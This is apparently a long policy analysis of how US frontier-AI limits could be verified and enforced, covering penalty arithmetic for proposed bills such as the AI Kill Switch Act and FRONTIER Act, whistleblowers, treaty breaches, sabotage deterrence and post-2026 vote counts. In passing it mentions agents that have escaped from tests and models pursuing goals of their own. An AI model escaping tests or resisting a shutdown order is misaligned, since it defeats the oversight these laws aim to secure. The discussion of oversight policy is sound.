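Cryptographers have worked for decades on methods that let one side run an agreed program on its private data and prove that the result is correct without revealing the data. Lawfare suggests that the United States and China could use such methods to check each other's compliance. Each could confirm, for example, that the other's training run stayed below the cap without learning anything else about it. Some of these techniques are still far too slow for a whole frontier training run, so most plans rely on a secure data centre that both sides trust.

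Building hardware that both sides trust is hard. China and the United States would each suspect the other's chips of containing back doors. Scher and Thiergart think it might take years of joint work to produce hardware that both accept. The MIRI system would avoid this problem by repeating the same calculation on different kinds of machine. For their recorder, Cankaya and colleagues try to avoid the need for shared trust by splitting the light in the optical cable, so that the operator can see exactly what the inspectors receive.

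There are also low-tech precautions. Shavit suggests removing the storage from selected chips and taking the chips to a neutral place, so that inspectors never enter the data centre. Scher and Thiergart mention inspectors who live on site and have little contact with home.

Scher and Thiergart emphasise that more access can make up for missing technology. An inspector who is allowed to read all the code doesn't need a sealed processor or a network recorder, but neither government is likely to allow that much access to its best models. An agreement signed before the hardware is ready would therefore have to expose more secrets or leave more opportunities to cheat.

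## What would happen to those who break the rules?

Detection deters cheating only if violators face consequences. A company can lose money, customers and suppliers, and its executives can go to prison. No court can impose such penalties on China or the United States, so each would have to rely on threats or on what it could withhold from the other.

### Fines

The bills in Congress differ widely in what they would charge.

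| Bill | Violation | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | Defying an emergency order | Up to $20 million a day |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Anything else, such as having no way to shut a model down | Up to $2 million a day |
| FRONTIER Act | Defying an emergency order | Up to $10 million per violation per day; prison if wilful |
| FRONTIER Act | Hiding an incident, or not hiring a verifier | Up to $1 million per violation per day |
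| FRONTIER Act | Working on a frontier model without registering | $10,000 a day |
| Risk Evaluation Act | Refusing the government's tests | At least $1 million a day |

Under the AI Kill Switch Act, the homeland security secretary could fine a company only after giving it notice and an opportunity for a hearing, and would have to consider whether it had acted in good faith and reported the violation itself. The Senate's Risk Evaluation Act sets a minimum fine instead of a maximum, so officials could not impose a token one.

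Suppose a company has revenue of $65 billion a year. Then

$65 billion ÷ 365 = $178 million a day

$20 million ÷ $178 million = 11%

$2 million ÷ $178 million = 1%

Whether 11% is enough depends on what the company would lose by obeying. If the order covers a model that brings in half the company's revenue, and half of that revenue goes to running the model, obeying costs about $45 million a day, while defying the order costs $20 million. Financially, the company would be better off defying it, unless most customers would switch to one of its other models.

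The smaller fine, $2 million a day, may work better because going without a shutdown mechanism would cost $730 million a year, and building one should cost far less.

Fines deter violations least when a company can hide them. Suppose a company conceals an incident for 100 days and has a 20% chance of being caught. Under the FRONTIER Act, its expected fine would be 20% of $100 million, or $20 million, which the company earns in less than three hours.

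Flat fines also hurt smaller companies more. The smallest company covered by the AI Kill Switch Act earns $500 million a year, or $1.4 million a day, so a fine of $20 million a day would soon bankrupt it. The European Union's AI Act avoids this by letting officials fine developers of general-purpose models up to 3% of their worldwide annual turnover, which would be almost $2 billion for the larger company. Congress could similarly set the daily fine for defying an order at, say, half of daily revenue, with a minimum for start-ups that have no revenue.

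Even a very large fine doesn't always lower a company's share price. In 2019 Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion for breaking an earlier privacy order, and its share price rose when the news came out. At its highest rate, the AI Kill Switch Act's fine would take 250 days to reach that amount.

Some critics think penalties would make companies less careful. In Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026), Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, predicts that companies would do only the minimum the government required, "as opposed to competing on safety". That could happen if the law required a checklist of shutdown features. The objection is weaker against an order to stop one particular model, because the company either stops it or doesn't.

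### Prison, injunctions and suppliers

The FRONTIER Act has stronger measures for a company that would rather pay penalties than comply. The attorney general could ask the federal court in Washington to enforce an emergency order, and the judge would have to issue an injunction if the government showed that somebody had violated the order or was about to. The government would not have to prove irreparable harm, which is normally required, and the company could not use that case to challenge a final order. A company that ignored the injunction would be in contempt of court, which can mean fines that rise until it complies and jail for the people responsible.

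Anyone who wilfully violated an emergency order, or directed others to, could also get up to ten years in prison. An executive would have to serve that sentence personally, whereas shareholders can pay an executive's fine. Wilfulness would be fairly easy to prove against somebody who had received a written order, and harder to prove under a ban as vague as the one in the Sanders–Casar bill.

The AI Kill Switch Act has no criminal penalties, but officials could ask the attorney general to sue. The AI developer would operate the switch. Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* notes that the Department of Homeland Security would get no direct access to developers' servers. If a developer refused to act, the department would need a court's help.

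The government might get faster help from the company's suppliers. An order under the FRONTIER Act would also bind anyone who knew of it and acted with the developer, which would presumably include a cloud company that kept running a suspended model. OpenAI and Anthropic both rent much of their computing power, so Microsoft or Amazon could cut off either developer even if it refused to stop.

Losing American suppliers can hurt a company more than a fine, as the case of the Chinese telecoms company ZTE shows. In 2017 ZTE agreed to pay up to $1.19 billion for illegal sales to Iran and North Korea, and stayed in business. In April 2018 the Commerce Department found that ZTE had lied about disciplining the staff involved, and barred American companies from supplying it. Within a month ZTE had halted its main operations. But Trump intervened after a request from Xi, and by July the department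 had lifted the ban in return for $1 billion and another $400 million in escrow. A penalty this severe works quickly, but also gives the company and its government a strong reason to seek a deal with the president.

Existing export law doesn't clearly let officials deny chips to an American developer in the United States, so Congress would have to add that penalty. Losing federal contracts would hurt a developer much less than losing access to chips. Anthropic's $200 million Pentagon contract was worth little more than one day's revenue to a company earning $65 billion a year.

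Victims could sue for damages, but neither House bill gives them a new right to sue a developer, so they would have to rely on ordinary negligence law. A proposed Senate bill would make this easier. According to Mondaq's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability*, it would void contract terms that waive a customer's rights, and apply joint and several liability where two parties both contributed to the harm, which normally lets a victim collect the full sum from either. The threat of lawsuits can make companies careful about harms they could afford to pay for. But a $1 trillion catastrophe would bankrupt any developer, so the threat of damages gives it no additional reason to guard against a $5 trillion one.

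The FRONTIER Act would largely protect verifiers from lawsuits over catastrophes. A suit could succeed only if someone died or was seriously injured and the plaintiff proved wilful misconduct by clear and convincing evidence. A careless verifier would therefore mainly risk losing its licence. Without this protection, few firms might agree to verify models, but Congress could cap the damages instead.

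### Who would enforce the rules?

The Commerce Department centre that tests frontier models has a budget of $10 million a year and cannot fine anyone or compel anyone to hand over a model. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick created the centre in its present form, and that an earlier House draft would have put it into law. Without such a law, the next commerce secretary could close it.

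BIS, the export-control bureau, has around 600 staff and got about $235 million for 2026. Its agents can make arrests, and it can fine companies or blacklist foreign ones. But it also polices exports of machine tools, aircraft parts and thousands of other products, and the Megaspeed case suggests it struggles to act quickly even on chips.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission has about 2,800 staff and a budget of nearly $1 billion, most of which comes from the companies it regulates. It has permanent inspectors at every nuclear power plant. In 1987 it shut down the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania because operators had been sleeping in the control room. The plant stayed closed for about two years, which cost its owner far more than the $1.25 million fine. The part of the Federal Aviation Administration that handles safety has more than 7,000 staff and can ground a whole type of aircraft, as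 it did with Boeing's 737 MAX in 2019.

An AI regulator could be much smaller than the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, because it would have fewer companies to watch. The commission has about 30 staff for each of the country's 94 reactors. The same ratio for the five or so largest AI developers would mean about 150 people. Hiring them would be hard, since federal salaries mostly stop at around $200,000 and leading AI researchers can earn millions.

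The AI Kill Switch Act would give the work to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which lost about a third of its staff in 2025. The agency knows how to investigate a hack but would have to learn how to judge whether a model had pursued a goal of its own.

Enforcement also depends on the president, who appoints the attorney general. Under the July version of the FRONTIER Act, state attorneys general could sue a developer that hid an incident or refused to hire a verifier, but only the US attorney general could enforce an emergency order. If the Justice Department brought its own case over the same violation, the state's case would have to wait. An administration friendly to the developer could therefore take over a case and settle it for a small penalty. Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) lists the frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois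 among those the bill aimed to displace, so states would also lose their own rules. Trahan's November version would keep stricter state laws and let states continue to enforce them.

### What whistleblowers add

Employees are often the only people who could know that a company has hidden an incident. If legal protection persuaded more of them to speak, and the company's chance of being caught rose from the 20% in the example above to 60%, the expected fine would triple to $60 million. That is still a third of a day's revenue, too little to deter the company. Protection helps more by exposing violations, because once officials know of a dangerous model, they can use the stronger powers.

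The FRONTIER Act would let anyone report an incident to the government in confidence, but it would not prohibit a company from firing an employee who did. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a separate House bill by Jay Obernolte, would prohibit such firings. It went to committee in May 2025, but by late November 2026 the committee had not held a session to amend and vote on it (a markup), according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026).

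California's SB 53 protects whistleblowers who work on catastrophic risks, but not every engineer who might notice such a risk. Utah's failed bill would have given whistleblowers a right to sue, Broadband Breakfast reports.

Whistleblower protection matters because AI companies have had ways to keep people quiet. Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to sign agreements not to criticise the company, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. OpenAI dropped the practice after it became public.

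Congress could also pay people who report violations. The Securities and Exchange Commission gives whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the money it collects in large cases, and has paid out more than $2 billion. A Senate amendment would reward people who report export violations, which could help the government find smuggled chips. Rewards could also cover secret training runs, though a share of a $1 million fine would not make up for losing a career in AI.

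A reworked FRONTIER Act would require developers to disclose recursive self-improvement and have it audited, according to a Politico report that Lau and colleagues cite. An engineer at the company would be well placed to notice if it hid this work, but fewer people will see it if AI systems do more of the research. Employees also can't report what they don't understand, and Nat Purser of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which supports compulsory audits, warns in the Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) that it is getting harder to understand why models do what they do.

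### When a country breaks an agreement

If inspectors found an undeclared data centre in China, Washington would probably start by asking for an explanation. Most arms treaties set up a commission for this, because some apparent violations are mistakes. A hidden training run could finish while diplomats talk, so consultation needs a deadline, which MIRI's draft sets at five days.

The United States could next suspend some of its own duties. International law lets one party to a treaty end it, or suspend all or part of it, after a serious breach by the other. In February 2023 Russia suspended its participation in New START, the treaty on long-range nuclear weapons. The United States stopped sending Russia data about US missiles, but both governments said they would keep to the limits on warheads. Similarly, the United States could stop admitting Chinese inspectors while keeping its cap on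 training.

Restoring chip controls would put more pressure on China, but slowly. If the United States had sold China 500,000 chips a year for three years, a new ban would leave 1.5 million of them running. An American negotiator should therefore prefer to rent China computing power in other countries rather than sell it chips, because Washington could cut off that access the same day. China would prefer chips on its own soil because Washington could not cut those off.

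Sanctions on Chinese banks or technology companies would do wider damage, including to Americans. China could retaliate by cutting off rare earth exports, as it threatened to do in 2025. A president might therefore hesitate to impose such sanctions without clear proof of a large violation.

Withdrawing from the agreement is the last legal step. The United States could then race, but China would no longer be bound by any of the remaining limits or inspections. Withdrawal would give China what it wanted if it had cheated because it wanted a race.

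### The missile that ended the INF Treaty

The dispute that ended the INF Treaty shows how slowly this can go. According to American intelligence, Russia began developing a forbidden cruise missile, the 9M729, in the mid-2000s. It tested the missile at long range from a fixed launcher, which the treaty allowed for missiles meant for ships or aircraft, and then at shorter range from a mobile launcher. Each test could look legal, but together they helped Russia develop a mobile missile with a forbidden range. The treaty's inspections had ended in 2001, so the Americans had to rely on intelligence.

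The Obama administration raised the matter with Moscow in 2013 and publicly accused Russia in 2014. Russia denied it and accused the United States of its own violations. The treaty's commission met in 2016 and 2017 without result. The United States sanctioned two Russian companies involved and began research on a missile of its own, but by the end of 2018 Russia had deployed several battalions of the 9M729. In January 2019 Russia displayed what it said was the missile and claimed a range of 480 km, just under the 500 km where the treaty's ban began. American officials replied that nobody can tell a missile's range by looking at it. The United States left the treaty that August and, 16 days later, tested a missile the treaty had banned.

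So the United States detected the cheating but couldn't prove it to Russia's satisfaction or stop it, and more than five years passed between the public accusation and withdrawal. A government cheating on an AI agreement might need only a few months. We calculated earlier that a one in three chance of getting caught could be enough to deter a government, but that assumed the other side would respond in time.

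An earlier dispute, over a Soviet radar, ended better. In 1983 American satellites spotted the large radar near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia, in a place where the ABM Treaty forbade it. The Soviet Union insisted that it was for tracking spacecraft. The United States refused to sign a new agreement on long-range weapons until the radar was gone, and in 1989 Moscow admitted the violation and agreed to tear it down. Mikhail Gorbachev wanted the new agreement, whereas Vladimir Putin had called the INF Treaty a bad deal for Russia, which suggests that penalties work on governments that still want what the treaty offers.

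### Deterrence by sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang (2025) describe a threat that doesn't depend on a treaty. Hendrycks runs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang now leads AI development at Meta. They expect that if one country came close to dominating the world through AI, its rivals would sabotage its AI projects. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and argue that the great powers are already in this position.

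A rival could first spy on the project, then use hackers or an insider to secretly corrupt a training run. If that failed, it could attack the power supply or cooling, and finally bomb the data centre. The threat of sabotage deters a country only if its rival can see the project, can damage it and seems willing to do so. That country must also believe that its data centres will be safe if it holds back. *Superintelligence Strategy* therefore recommends that governments explain in advance how they would escalate, build large data centres far from cities, and accept some inspections that show their projects are harmless.

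Critics object that nobody knows which project would justify an attack. Nuclear deterrence has a fairly clear trigger, because a nuclear explosion is unmistakable, while AI improves a little with every model. One proposed answer is to focus on AI systems that do AI research without people, because they might let one country suddenly pull ahead. This narrows the problem but doesn't solve it, because American companies already automate part of their research, and Beijing might not be able to tell when they had automated nearly all of it.

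Projects may also be hard to find or destroy. Hendrycks and his co-authors think that a leading project is too large to keep secret from a determined intelligence service. This is convincing for a site with a million chips and thousands of staff, but much less so for 10,000 chips inside a steelworks. Bombing a data centre might not end the project either, because developers save copies of a model throughout training and could continue on other chips if one copy survived elsewhere. Around 2010 the Stuxnet computer worm, widely attributed to the United States and Israel, wrecked about 1,000 of Iran's uranium centrifuges, but Iran replaced them and kept enriching.

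The most serious objection is that sabotage could start a war. In *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage* (2025), Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr of the RAND Corporation doubt that MAIM would be as stable as nuclear deterrence. A nuclear power threatens to retaliate after an attack, so peace continues as long as nobody strikes. Under MAIM, a government has to strike first, on uncertain evidence, before its rival finishes developing the AI. Hendrycks and Adam Khoja reply in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025) that the alternatives are worse. They argue that a government that feared permanent domination would consider sabotage even without a doctrine, and that agreed expectations might limit the sabotage to cyberattacks.

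That is a good reason for the two governments to discuss the danger, but a weaker reason to rely on the threat. The threat is more credible against large declared data centres, which inspectors can already watch, than against the hidden sites they would miss. It could also undermine an agreement, because a list of declared sites could be used to choose targets, and a government that expected sabotage would have another reason to keep some of its chips off the list.

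## Which options could win enough votes, and when?

Emergency orders, licences and caps on training all need an act of Congress. The November 2026 elections gave the Democrats control of both chambers from January 2027, which makes such an act more likely. But President Trump can veto it until January 2029, and the Democrats can't override him without many Republican votes.

### The count after the midterms

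By 3 December the Democrats had won 260 of the 435 House seats and 56 of the 100 Senate seats, according to CNA's *US Democrats reach 260 House seats after midterm elections*. Two House seats in Louisiana go to runoffs on 12 December, and Republicans will probably win both. If they do, and everybody votes:

| Step | Votes needed | Democrats | Republicans needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass a bill in the House | 218 | 260 | None |
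| End debate in the Senate | 60 | 56 | 4 of 44 |
| Override a veto in the House | 290 | 260 | 30 of 175 |
| Override a veto in the Senate | 67 | 56 | 11 of 44 |

The last column assumes that every Democrat votes in favour, which is unlikely on AI. The party can lose 42 votes in the House and still pass a bill without Republican help. The Congressional Progressive Caucus had nearly 100 members before the election, so half of them could defeat a bill they found too weak. The same number of moderates could defeat a ban.

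A Senate majority could abolish the 60-vote rule, but that would achieve little before 2029, because Trump could veto whatever passed. Budget bills already need only a simple majority, but they have to deal mainly with taxes and spending. Congress could therefore use one to tax data centres or pay for model testing, but not to require a licence for a training run.

Boston 25 News' *Election 2026* (2026) reports that Trump told the *New York Times* after the election that he has "total veto power, so they have to come to us", and that he was open to good ideas. Congress overrode only one veto in his first term, in January 2021, on the annual defence bill. He had rejected that bill partly because it left in place a law that shields internet platforms from lawsuits. Members of both parties dislike voting against soldiers' pay, so a limit on AI has its best chance of becoming law over a president's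 opposition if it is part of a defence bill.

### Until 3 January 2027

The outgoing Congress is using the defence bill this way for the three chip export bills. House Speaker Mike Johnson and the Democratic leader, Hakeem Jeffries, both support adding chip restrictions to it, according to Lau and colleagues.

According to Eastland, Senator Jim Banks, who sponsored last year's failed chip measure, says Nvidia spent $5 million and hired dozens of lobbyists to stop it. The company's influence has since collapsed. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned on 12 November over a relationship with the former Megaspeed executive suspected of being a Chinese intelligence asset, and returned 11 days later after Trump lobbied the board. Some conservatives still object to the restrictions. In *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026), the columnist Todd Tiahrt argued for a defence bill without them,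 to protect the American chip industry.

Another bill, the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act, would speed up approvals for projects on federal land, including data centres. It passed the Senate by 62 votes to 33 on 20 November, with 14 Democrats in favour, and the House began debating it on 1 December (Utah Public Radio's *Passionate debate in the House as bipartisan BAAJA bill takes a step* (2026)). Those 14 votes came after an election in which data centres were a major issue, and they equal about a quarter of the Democrats' future Senate majority. A national moratorium would therefore have trouble getting 50 votes, let alone 60.

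Neither bill limits what an American company may train. The bills that would set such limits will lapse in January without a vote in either chamber.

### Divided government, 2027 and 2028

The FRONTIER Act is in the strongest position. It has 11 co-sponsors from both parties, according to Crowell & Moring. Nathaniel Moran, the Republican behind the AI Kill Switch Act, will help lead a new AI Safety and Innovation Caucus of more than two dozen House members. Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat, want to make developers and operators of AI agents liable for hacking. Representative Josh Gottheimer's Stop Rogue AI Act would have a federal agency write security standards for organisations that use agents. This proposal is mild enough that Congress could add it to almost any larger bill.

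Forecasts of what will pass differ. Shakeel Hashim of the newsletter Transformer predicted that a bill on frontier models would pass in the first months of 2027 and that Trump might sign it (Newsroom America, *Democrats Win AI Mandate in Midterms*, 2026). Three speakers on opposite sides of the argument over state laws were more doubtful at a Washington panel on 1 December. Two did not expect a comprehensive law within a year, and the third, an industry lobbyist, expected some movement but questioned how comprehensive it would be (Keith, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, 2026).

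The Democrats' early schedule supports the sceptics. They have planned their first hundred days around living costs and intend to vote quickly on Medicaid and health insurance subsidies, according to The Korea Times' *Democrats clinch historic House majority of at least 259 seats* (2026). They also haven't settled who will write AI bills. Senator John Hickenlooper proposed a select committee and Senator Chris Van Hollen a joint committee of both chambers, but Kasanmascheff reports that some future committee chairs worry a new committee would complicate work they have already begun. Van Hollen then lost a leadership contest to Chuck Schumer, who hasn't said what he thinks of the idea.

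If a separate bill stalls, its supporters can try to add its provisions to the defence bills due in late 2027 and late 2028. The emergency power over models that threaten national security would fit in a defence bill more easily than licensing rules for private verifiers.

Committees can also act without passing a bill. From January, Democratic chairs can subpoena documents and question executives under oath, and Trump can't veto a subpoena. The chairs could learn how often agents have escaped from tests and how much AI research the laboratories have automated. These investigations wouldn't restrict anyone, but they would give Congress the evidence it needs to write a statute.

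### The bargain over state laws

Developers dislike following different rules in different states. A federal law could replace those rules, which is called preemption, and this is the most valuable concession that supporters of federal limits can offer in exchange for Republican votes and the president's signature.

In 2025, Republican leaders tried to preempt state AI laws without asking for much in return. Their budget bill included a ten-year moratorium on these laws, which the Senate removed by 99 votes to 1 on 1 July. Trump then signed Executive Order 14365 in December. The order set up a Justice Department task force to sue states over their AI laws, and it cut off some broadband grants to states with "onerous" laws. An executive order can't repeal a state law, so states could still resist. Colorado replaced its AI law with a milder one in May 2026, before any court had ruled on suits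 by xAI and the Justice Department, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan's first draft, in June, offered federal rules in exchange for a three-year ban on certain state laws, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). In a letter, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states opposed such a ban. The bill Obernolte and Trahan introduced in July was narrower. Section 9(b) would stop states only from adding their own requirements for AI developers on risk transparency, audits and incident reporting. States could still protect children, regulate companies that use AI and set conditions for their own purchases.

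Trahan's November outline makes the federal rules a minimum that states can exceed, which removes most of what industry would have gained. Obernolte hasn't agreed to the change, and Lau and colleagues cite a Politico report that Trahan may go ahead without him. He had presented the July bill as giving developers "clear rules of the road", according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

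Trahan doesn't need Obernolte's vote in the House, but she needs support from four Republican senators and probably Trump, whose legislative framework calls for a "minimally burdensome national standard". Under a federal minimum, companies would still have to check the laws of 50 states, so industry would have little reason to lobby those Republicans for it. The minimum would also be hard to apply if a state's rule was stricter in one way and looser in another, because someone would have to decide whether the rule was "more protective".

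A compromise might preempt state law only on catastrophic risks from the largest developers, impose strong federal duties in return, and expire after a few years. Doug Fiefia, the Utah Republican whose AI bill the White House helped to defeat, has suggested a similar division, with the federal government handling catastrophic risks and the states keeping children's safety, deepfakes and fraud. But he objects to a three-year freeze because "three years is a lifetime in AI", so he might not accept preemption for that long unless Congress could update the federal duties in the meantime.

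The bargain may become easier with time. Democrats gained six governorships in November and took full control of six more states. If several of these states pass their own frontier laws in 2027, developers will be willing to accept more federal regulation in return for a single set of rules. The trade group CCIA already counts 131 state AI laws enacted in 2025 and says preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035. Broadband Breakfast points out that this estimate depends on CCIA's own assumptions. Nearly all of the money is tax revenue that CCIA expects from faster AI adoption, so Congress can learn almost nothing from the estimate about what safety duties would cost five companies.

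### Data centres and models

In an NBC exit poll, 76% of voters said they would oppose a data centre in their community. Nazzaro and Frazin report in *Voters fiercely reject data centers* that 23% of respondents called data centres "crucial" to their vote for Congress and another 33% called them a "major" factor. Crowell & Moring describe the question about the vote for Congress as covering both AI and data centres.

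Probably few of these voters were thinking about dangerous models. The Conversation's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026) describes an August 2026 survey of 1,000 adults in which 65% of respondents, and 52% of Republicans, opposed a local data centre. Asked why, 28% mentioned the environment, 15% their quality of life and 10% utility bills. Only 13% expressed a broad distrust of AI or its industry. Still, CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that voters who expect AI to do more harm than good oppose local data centres, while those who expect it to help society are more open to them.

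Members of Congress are more divided by party on data centres than on AI safety and regulation. Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) rated them from 1 (sceptic) to 5 (booster) on their votes and statements. On data centres the average Republican scored 3.64 and the average Democrat 1.97, but on safety and regulation the party averages were close. This suggests that a bill on models has a better chance of Republican votes than a bill on data centres. However, Congress has hardly voted on model safety yet, so the safety scores must depend mostly on members' statements.

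Pollsters have asked about the speed of AI development, a pause and superintelligence. Pew Research Center (*Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly*, 2026), YouGov (2026) and Associated Press–NORC (described in the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*, 2026) all asked about speed. Data for Progress, a progressive polling firm, asked voters about the Sanders–Casar bill for an AI pause (Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause*). Public First, polling for Politico, asked people in six countries about a pause, according to a Ukrainian report, IRTAFAX's *Розвиток ШІ хочуть пригальмувати* (2026). Mousicos's *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (2026) includes a survey of voters about companies that build superintelligence.

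| 2026 | Who answered | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17–23 February | US adults (Pew) | How fast is AI advancing? | 63% too quickly, 19% about right, 2% too slowly, 16% not sure |
| 29 May–1 June | Americans (YouGov) | The same | Too quickly: 71% of Democrats, 66% of Republicans |
| Early September | Over 1,300 likely voters (Data for Progress) | Pause advanced AI temporarily and ban superintelligence permanently? | 68% support, 25% oppose; 63% of Republicans support |
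| 13–15 September | Over 2,000 people in each country (Public First) | Pause more powerful AI, or continue? | Trump's 2024 voters: 44% pause, 40% continue |
| 24–28 September | US adults (AP–NORC) | How fast is AI developing? | 64% too fast, 27% about right, 8% too slow |
| October | US voters (Mousicos) | Should companies build superintelligent AI? | Over half opposed |

The Data for Progress question combined a temporary pause with a permanent ban, so people who wanted only one had to accept or reject both. When Public First gave respondents a reason for each side, Trump's voters split almost evenly. Nearly half of those voters also thought the United States should stay ahead of other countries in AI even if that meant taking risks. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found in September that Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it.

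Mild limits are more popular. In Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 86% supported independent safety standards for AI companies, and 73% were concerned about a threat to human survival. A senator who votes for audits therefore takes almost no risk with voters, while one who votes for a ban relies on public support that may not last. *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), a survey of 2,000 adults by the firm Bryson Gillette for the Future of Life Institute, found that people's knowledge of AI was broad but not deep. An advertising campaign can quickly change opinions based on such knowledge.

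Neither party has a clear lead in public trust on AI. In the AP–NORC poll, 23% trusted Democrats more on the issue, 21% trusted Republicans more and 39% trusted neither (Pointer, 2026, *Poll Finds 64 Percent Of Americans Say AI Is Developing Too Fast*).

### Who is pushing, and who is paying

Progressive Democrats want the strictest limits. Two newly elected members from Michigan will join Casar and Bernie Sanders. Senator-elect Abdul El-Sayed wants to ban superintelligence and recursive self-improvement, and Representative-elect William Lawrence called for a pause on AI development. Trahan, Ted Lieu and Senator Mark Warner prefer tests, audits and shutdown powers. So does Scott Wiener, who wrote California's frontier AI law and enters the House in January.

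Republicans disagree at least as much. Trump rejects regulation, Hawley wants mandatory tests, and Obernolte wants moderate federal rules that override state ones. Banks and other China hawks support chip controls, but that is little evidence of how they would vote on limits for American labs. Some Republicans can defy the White House on AI and still win elections. Four months after the White House opposed his bill, Fiefia beat a sitting state senator in a Republican primary by 69.5% to 30.5%, according to Broadband Breakfast, though many things can affect a single local race.

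Anthropic and OpenAI have both endorsed preparing for a slowdown, and Dario Amodei supports compulsory tests. CCIA, which represents many large technology companies, wants a uniform national standard, and its president says Congress must first define what an AI audit would measure. Unions have concentrated on jobs. The Teamsters opposed the 2025 moratorium because, among other things, it would have stopped states from regulating driverless trucks, but that concern gives a union no particular reason to support a cap on training compute. Among safety groups, ControlAI wants a ban on superintelligence, while others, such as Fathom, support private verifiers.

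Candidates backed by AI money did badly in the midterms. Leading the Future, a political committee that backs candidates who favour light national rules, began in 2025 with more than $100 million, mostly from the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Anthropic gave $20 million to an opposing group. Elon Musk gave $158 million to a committee supporting Ken Paxton for the Senate in Texas, according to Bangladesh Chronicle's *US midterm results*, and Paxton lost. Senator Darline Graham of South Carolina, who took $4.5 million from AI donors, also lost.

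The industry may still be influential despite those defeats, because voters were mainly angry about prices and the war with Iran. Banks's account of the 2025 chip bill is a better guide to what money can do. Nvidia's $5 million of lobbying on one clause achieved more than Musk's $158 million in an election. Verification rules are also technical, so few voters will notice if lawmakers weaken them in committee.

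### After January 2029

The Constitution bars Trump from a third term. If his successor supports limits on frontier AI, the Democrats' present numbers would leave them four Republican votes short in the Senate, a gap they could close by abolishing the 60-vote rule. Those numbers could change in November 2028, when voters elect a new House and a third of the Senate. Even a willing president and Congress would probably need most of 2029 to pass a licensing law, and an agency would then have to write the rules.

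Several possible candidates have a record on AI, though some of it predates the break-ins of 2026:

- JD Vance, the vice-president, told a summit in Paris in February 2025 that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the AI future. Asked about a pause later that year, he worried that China would not pause too.
- Josh Hawley co-wrote the bill for compulsory federal testing.
- Ron DeSantis, Florida's governor, opposed federal preemption in 2025 and proposed state rules on AI and data centres.
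- Gavin Newsom, California's governor, vetoed a bill in 2024 that would have required safety plans and shutdown capability for the largest models. He objected that it singled out models by size and cost. A year later he signed the milder SB 53.
- Ro Khanna wants to license training and forbid recursive self-improvement until safeguards exist.
- Chris Murphy is working with Hawley on liability for AI agents.

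Strict limits would probably still face a veto if Vance became president. Newsom's record suggests he would sign a law on transparency and incident reporting, but he might hesitate over a licensing requirement based on compute alone. Of the six, only Khanna has proposed anything close to a pause.

### What could change the count

A serious AI accident could win more Republican votes for AI restrictions than any lobbying campaign. In 1937, a medicine made with a poisonous solvent killed more than 100 Americans. A drug safety bill that had been before Congress since 1933 became law in 1938. In 1962, reports of birth defects from thalidomide, mostly in Europe, revived another stalled drug bill, and both chambers passed it unanimously.

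Disasters don't always have this effect. The Deepwater Horizon oil rig exploded in April 2010, killing 11 workers and causing an enormous spill. The House passed a bill on drilling safety, but the Senate never voted on it, even though the Democrats and their allies held 59 Senate seats, more than they will have in January. After Lehman Brothers collapsed in 2008, Congress took 22 months to pass the Dodd-Frank Act on banking, which got exactly 60 votes in the Senate, three of them from Republicans.

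In both drug cases, Congress had a bill ready, and few people defended the product. Congress has AI bills too, but the Hugging Face break-in hurt nobody, and five months later neither chamber has voted on a response. The break-in doesn't seem to have changed public opinion much either, since about as many people thought AI was moving too fast in September as in February, though the two polls gave respondents different answers to choose from.

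An accident that killed people would matter more, and its effect would depend on whether the model was American or Chinese. Deaths caused by an American laboratory's agent would help supporters of emergency orders and licences. If the model were Chinese, many of the same senators might conclude that the United States needed tighter chip controls and a faster programme of its own.
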